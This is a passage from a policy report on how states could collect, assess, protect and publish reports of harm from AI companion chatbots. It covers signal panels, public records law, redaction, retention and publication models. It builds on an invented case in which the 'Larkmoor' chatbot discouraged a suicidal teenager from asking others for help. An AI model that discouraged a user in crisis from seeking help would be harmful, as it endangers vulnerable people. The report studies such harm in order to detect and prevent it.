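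An office shouldn't always wait for a good study, which takes months or years, before warning the public. If the harm is grave and the advice places little burden on people, a few solid cases can justify a warning. It might read: "Four people have reported that Larkmoor discouraged them from asking others for help in a crisis. We do not know how often this happens. If you are struggling, please tell someone you trust, or call or text 988." The New Zealand experience is a reason to keep the warning brief and factual, without a dramatic personal story. The warning will itself prompt more reports, so analysts should treat its date like the date of any other news story.

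### Who decides, and when to close a signal

The people who find a pattern become attached to it, so someone else should decide what to do about it. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, the agency or a national regulator validates a signal. The signal is then confirmed in a separate step, and an expert committee on drug safety assesses it. A state could manage with a panel of four or five people, including a psychiatrist, a statistician and someone who understands how companies build and update chatbots. Members with a stake in the outcome, such as company consultants, expert witnesses in chatbot lawsuits and campaigners for new laws, could give evidence but not vote.

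The panel would recommend an action, and a named official, such as the state's health director, would approve or reject it in writing. In an emergency, the official could issue a warning the same day and have the panel review it within a week. The attorney general decides separately whether to sue and need not follow the panel's judgment about whether a case is proven.

Every signal needs an end, or the list will fill up with old suspicions that nobody is working on. The panel could close one for any of these reasons:

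- The evidence supports the signal, and the company or the state has acted.
- The evidence points to another explanation, such as publicity or a coding change.
- The evidence is too thin to decide, and staff will look again on a set date or when a set number of new cases arrive.

A lack of new reports is a weak reason to close a signal, since users may have stopped reporting or left the app. Cutroneo and colleagues also caution against treating an ordinary PRR as evidence that a drug is safe. For Larkmoor, the panel might require six months without a matching event and 300 new test conversations without a discouraging reply, which would make a true rate above about 1% unlikely. The office should publish its reasons for closing the signal and the version they apply to. If the company later brings back an old model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, staff should reopen the signal.

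## Protecting reporters and publishing the data

By the end of the invented Larkmoor investigation, the office holds four months of a 16-year-old's private conversations. Besides the self-harm, he may have written about his anxiety, the vodka he stole, his parents' arguments and a girl he likes, and neither his parents nor the girl agreed to appear in a state database.

Conversations shared to document harm to one person can also reveal information about someone else. After a California couple sued OpenAI over their 16-year-old son's death, PolitiFact quoted messages from court records and from transcripts the family provided. In one, the boy wrote that his brother was "friends with what I show him". The parents had good reason to share the conversations, but that message also describes the brother's relationship with him.

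### What the FTC released and removed

The FTC's release of complaints to journalists shows how hard it is to remove identities from such accounts. In FedScoop's *OpenAI Data Recovery Denial*, a file of those complaints, the FTC replaced names, email addresses, links and case numbers with a code for personal privacy. It replaced some complaints entirely with another code, which refers to a section of the FTC Act. It also removed a link that one person had asked nobody outside the agency to open. But staff missed at least two full names that people had typed into their narratives.

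The complaints that Gizmodo published omit names, but most give the person's state, the month and an age band, followed by the whole story. One from Washington state adds that the conversation took place on 11 April 2025, lasted about 57 minutes and contained 71 exchanges. A neighbour would learn little from those numbers, but OpenAI could probably use them to find the account if it still had the conversation. Yet the redactions prevented Gizmodo from verifying the complaints.

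### Public records laws

In Florida, what people send to a state agency is generally public unless a statute exempts it. The Florida Attorney General's *File A Complaint* page warns that anyone can inspect the information people enter in its forms, and that even email addresses are public records. The office's *Email Attorney General* form has a similar warning about documents and attachments, which would include a chat log. Journalists do ask for complaints. In *Florida AG records on Trump*, Ciaramella published the office's reply, which offered consumer complaints "quickly and with no charge" and attached a redacted file about Trump University.

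The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 7030* (2026) would have kept everything about a reported violation involving companion chatbots confidential during an investigation. Afterwards, only personal details and the company's proprietary information would have stayed confidential. The bill's stated reasons included families' privacy and the risk of identity theft. It died in the House on 13 March, according to FastDemocracy (2026). Senators filed a second version, the Florida Senate's *SB 4-D* (2026), on 24 April, but it died five days later, according to BillSponsor's *Florida Senate Bill 4* (2026).

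The exemption would have been too narrow for Florida's planned AI Harms Reporting Form anyway. It covered only reports that the attorney general's department held about violations of particular laws. The form will take reports of harm whether or not anyone broke a law, and the state has not named the agency that will hold them. Only the legislature can create an exemption in Florida, so the agency could not make the reports confidential by promising confidentiality on the form.

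Pennsylvania's *Right-to-Know Law* protects complaints better. It exempts from disclosure complaints and other records of a noncriminal investigation, identifiable medical and psychiatric histories, personal phone numbers and email addresses, and a child's name, home address or birth date. The agency must prove that an exemption applies, and if only part of a public record is exempt, it must black out that part and release the rest.

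The exemption for complaints can cover even the existence of a complaint. In one case, a former employee of the state liquor board requested a complaint that he said a named colleague had made against him. The board refused to confirm that the complaint existed, because doing so would have identified the colleague as a complainant. Fizzano Cannon (2019) ruled for the board in *PA LCB v. D. Perretta*. If a chatbot company requested any complaint from a named user, an office could use the same reasoning to refuse without confirming that it had one.

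However, the judge explained that the exemption applies only when an agency uses investigative powers that the legislature has given it. The Department of State, which runs the chatbot form, has such powers over licensing. A court allowed it to withhold letters about the outcome of two investigations of doctors, according to Midpage's *Brown v. Pennsylvania Department of State* (2015). A health department that only collects and analyses reports might not qualify. It could still withhold medical histories and phone numbers, but might have to release much of what a family wrote about its quarrels. A state that wants a health department to run the system should therefore write confidentiality into the law that creates the system.

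### Lawsuits and health privacy law

An exemption from public records law does not normally stop a court from ordering an office to hand over a report. If the Larkmoor family sued, the company's lawyers could ask for everything the mother had told the state and look for inconsistencies with her testimony. If the parents were divorcing, the father's lawyer might want the same report to argue that she had failed to supervise their son.

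A legislature can offer stronger protection by creating a privilege, which keeps reports out of court. Congress did this in 2005 for certain safety information that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, with some exceptions. But a state privilege might not bind a federal court. A privilege could also prevent other injured families from using the reports to show that a company knew about a fault.

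HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the businesses that handle patient data for them. If the Larkmoor mother sends a hospital letter to an attorney general, the hospital must still protect its own copy, but HIPAA generally does not protect the copy she sent. HIPAA covers clinics run by some health departments, but it does not necessarily cover those departments' complaint files.

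The law matters more when a clinician wants to report. HIPAA allows doctors to give patient information, without the patient's consent, to a public health authority with legal power to collect it. A health department can be such an authority, but a consumer protection office usually is not. So a psychiatrist reporting to an attorney general would probably have to get the patient's permission or leave out anything that identified the patient. This is another reason to prefer a health department.

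### Anonymous reports and uploaded logs

An office that accepts anonymous reports does not know who sent them, while an office that accepts confidential reports knows but does not tell others. Anonymity is the best protection against a court order, because the office has no name to give. But staff cannot call the person back, and will find it harder to spot duplicates. Florida accepts anonymous reports on a different portal, which lets people send prosecutors screenshots and videos of threats of political violence, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces Launch of New Portal to Combat Violent*. Anonymity is less of a drawback there, because prosecutors can often find a public threat online without knowing who reported it, which they could not do with a private conversation.

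As a compromise, the office can give anonymous reporters a case number and a password so they can return to the website and answer questions. It should also warn them that a chat log may contain their name, and should not store the IP address they used to send the report.

Deciding how much of a chat log to collect is harder. The full Larkmoor log changed the case from "possible" to "probable", so relying on excerpts can lead to the wrong judgement. But any log the office collects could leak. For most reports, a few screenshots are enough. In serious cases, staff could let the reporter choose a range of dates to send, or read the log with them on a video call and keep only notes. Notes are safer to store, but a second assessor cannot check them against the original.

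Staff should ask for an exported file of the conversation, not a public link to it. In one of the complaints FedScoop posted, a user objected that OpenAI had added an option in July 2025 that let search engines list shared conversations, and had withdrawn it only after a public backlash. If someone sends a link anyway, staff should save the conversation and advise the person to delete the link.

Redaction reduces the danger but does not remove it. Suppose that software finds 98% of the names in a log that mentions names 300 times. It would miss about six, and the chance that it missed none is

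0.98^300 ≈ 0.002

Software that finds every name could still miss identifying details such as "my brother, who coaches the swimming team". Staff can replace names with labels such as "brother" and "school" in their working copy, but they should not assume this makes a log anonymous enough to publish.

The longer an office keeps a log, the more chances there are for a leak or a court order. Deleting it too early also has costs. The limits below are suggestions, and a state's own records law may require longer ones:

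| Material | Keep it for | What the office loses by deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details | One year after the last contact | The chance to ask more questions |
| Full chat log | Until two assessors have judged the case and any signal it supports has closed | The means to recheck their judgement |
| Narrative and excerpts, with names replaced | Ten years | The means to recode old cases when a new harm appears |
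| Codes, product and version | Permanently | The basis for comparing years |

Staff must stop deleting material as soon as a court order or records request covers it. Before they delete a log, they can record its hash, a short code that software calculates from the file and that changes if even one letter of the file changes. If the family produced the log in court three years later, staff could calculate the hash again and confirm that it was the file they had read.

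### Police, parents and the company

Users are less likely to mention drugs, threats or violence if police can read the database freely. An office could refuse to share reports with police unless someone is in immediate danger, the law on child abuse requires it, or a court orders it. It could also publish the number of police requests each year.

The drawback is that a prosecutor might miss evidence of a serious crime, but prosecutors have other ways to get it. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of a gunman who attacked Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Police can usually seek logs from a suspect's phone or from the company, with a warrant if necessary.

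An enforcement agency is less able to make this promise. *Process for Professional Licensing Complaints*, a Pennsylvania handout, explains that a prosecutor handling a licensing complaint can refer it to law enforcement or another agency. An agency that shares complaints this way should tell people so before they start writing.

A child's report may need to be kept from her parents. A 15-year-old may report that she told a companion she is gay, or that her father hits her. A letter to her home or a voicemail could reveal this to the person she fears, so the form should ask how to reach her safely, and staff should contact her only that way. The state should also specify in law when a parent can see a child's report, with an exception if disclosure could put the child at risk. Some parents will object, with reason, that they can't help a suicidal child if nobody tells them. If staff believe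 a child may be in danger, they should involve a safe adult and tell the child they are doing so.

An office should also consider who else might obtain a report after the company receives it. Character Technologies' bankruptcy raised the possibility that a buyer would acquire users' conversations, and a buyer might also acquire reports in the company's files. When a reporter consents to sharing, the office can let the company read the report on a state website without downloading it. If the company needs a copy, it should agree in writing to delete it after the investigation and not to train its models on it.

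Reporters can't weigh these risks unless the form describes them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's chatbot complaint page has no privacy or public records notice, though the online form may have one. A health department with a confidentiality law might write:

> We will not publish your name. Our staff can read your report. We will share it with the company only if you say yes. A court could order us to hand it over. If we think someone is in immediate danger, or someone is abusing a child, we may have to tell the police or child protection services.

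### How four details can identify a child

Removing names is not enough to protect people in published data either. Suppose that the state published this row about the Larkmoor case:

| Age and sex | County | App | Outcome | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, 16 | Alder | Larkmoor | Hospital care after self-harm | May 2026 |

Alder County, also invented, has 600 boys aged 16. If 1% of them use Larkmoor, the row could describe only six boys, and perhaps only one was in hospital that month. His classmates, who already know that he missed school, could learn from the row that he had harmed himself and used a companion.

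The office should first remove whatever tells readers least about the product. A parent elsewhere needs to know the app and the kind of harm, but not the county:

| Field | In the office's files | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Male, 16 | 13 to 17 |
| Place | Alder County | The whole state |
| Date | 11 May 2026 | April to June 2026 |
| Product | Larkmoor, character Juno, 28 April update | Larkmoor, 28 April update |
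| Outcome | Cut to the arm, two nights in hospital | Hospital care after self-harm |
| Circumstances | Exams, a friend who moved away, earlier anxiety | Withheld |

Suppose that the state has 325,000 teenagers in this age group, that 1% of them use Larkmoor, and that one in 400 of those users needs hospital care for self-harm in a three-month period:

325,000 × 0.01 / 400 ≈ 8

The row now fits about eight teenagers instead of one. A friend who knew that the boy used Larkmoor and had been in hospital might still suspect him, and Larkmoor Labs could search its records for likely matches. If eight seems too few, the office can publish the number of reports for each app and give outcomes only as totals across all apps.

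Totals can also reveal what an office meant to hide. Many health agencies replace small counts with a phrase such as "fewer than 5". Suppose that a table of hospital cases does this for children under 13, then gives 9 for ages 13 to 17, 14 for adults and 25 overall. Anyone can subtract:

25 − 9 − 14 = 2

Combining the first two groups into "under 18: 11" solves the problem. Frequent updates create a similar problem. If the total is 25 in May and 26 in June, readers know that the office added one case. A small office should publish once or twice a year, apart from urgent warnings.

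### Three ways to publish

Existing systems differ in how much of each report they publish:

| Model | What the public sees | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine reports (VAERS) | Individual reports without names, with a warning that they do not prove cause | Anyone can look for a pattern | People can quote the raw numbers without the warning |
| Consumer finance complaints (CFPB) | The person's own account, if they agree, without personal details | Readers learn what happened | The story itself may identify someone |
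| Summary tables | Counts only | Strongest privacy | Outsiders cannot check how staff coded the cases |

VAERS shows that a warning may not stop people from misusing published reports. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US health workers had to report deaths after vaccination whatever the apparent cause. Many of the first people vaccinated were old and ill, so the database received thousands of reports of deaths. Opponents of vaccination quoted the total as the number of people the vaccines had killed, although the government's website stated that a report did not establish a cause. An office that published each report on an AI companion could expect people to misuse reports of deaths in the same way. Misuse would be easier when there were few reports, because one family's campaign could double an app's total.

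The CFPB began publishing complaint narratives in 2015. People choose whether to include theirs, and companies can select a public response from a standard list. This works for a credit card dispute because staff can remove the name and account number without losing the point of the complaint. In an account of a breakdown, the details that explain the harm are often the ones a relative would recognise. Instead of publishing the full account, staff could write a two- or three-sentence summary and ask the reporter to approve it. For Larkmoor it might read: "A teenager told the chatbot that he planned to ask a parent for help. It discouraged him. He later needed hospital care."

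Summary tables are the safest way to publish the data, and legislators have chosen them for some company reports. As filed, the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 659* (2026) would have required companies to report on their crisis referrals each year without personal information about users. However, a table of harms would not have shown the pattern in Larkmoor's replies.

A small office could publish summary tables with approved summaries of the cases behind each signal. It could also let independent researchers study fuller records on its computers if they agreed not to identify anyone. This would take staff time, but outsiders could check the coding without the office publishing the records.

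### The dispute over unproven reports

Companies have good reason to worry about false blame. FedScoop noted that a company named in the FTC's complaints may not have caused the problem, or the allegation may have no basis. A user could leave an app because of a report that a chat log later disproves, and might never return.

One manufacturer sued the CPSC to keep SaferProducts.gov from publishing a report that linked its product to an infant's death. In 2012 a federal judge in Maryland blocked publication because he found the report misleading, and he let the company keep its name secret. Consumer groups appealed against the secrecy, and in 2014 an appeals court ruled that the public had a right to see the case records.

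Families and researchers also have a strong case for publication. If every report stays secret, each family may believe its experience was unique, and nobody outside the office can tell whether staff missed a pattern. The public learned about the FTC's chatbot complaints only because journalists requested them. That didn't serve the companies well either, since OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment to FedScoop and readers saw the accusations without an answer. Planned publication would at least give a company time to check its records and reply.

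Frazier argued that his proposed hotline would expose bad companies and also help honest ones compete. He also called for screening to reduce fake reports, and for assurances that personal information would stay out of public summaries. Companies and consumer groups already work under the CPSC's rules on comments and corrections.

An office for AI companions could adopt those rules for its case summaries, with a shorter comment period when a product may still be dangerous. It should not rank apps by their number of reports. Companies that want a fairer comparison can supply their user numbers and hours of use, which the office should publish beside the report counts.

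To protect families from delay, the law should set a date for each publication so that a company cannot postpone it indefinitely by disputing details. The office should also publish how many cases it withheld and whether the reason was privacy, an active investigation or a company's objection.
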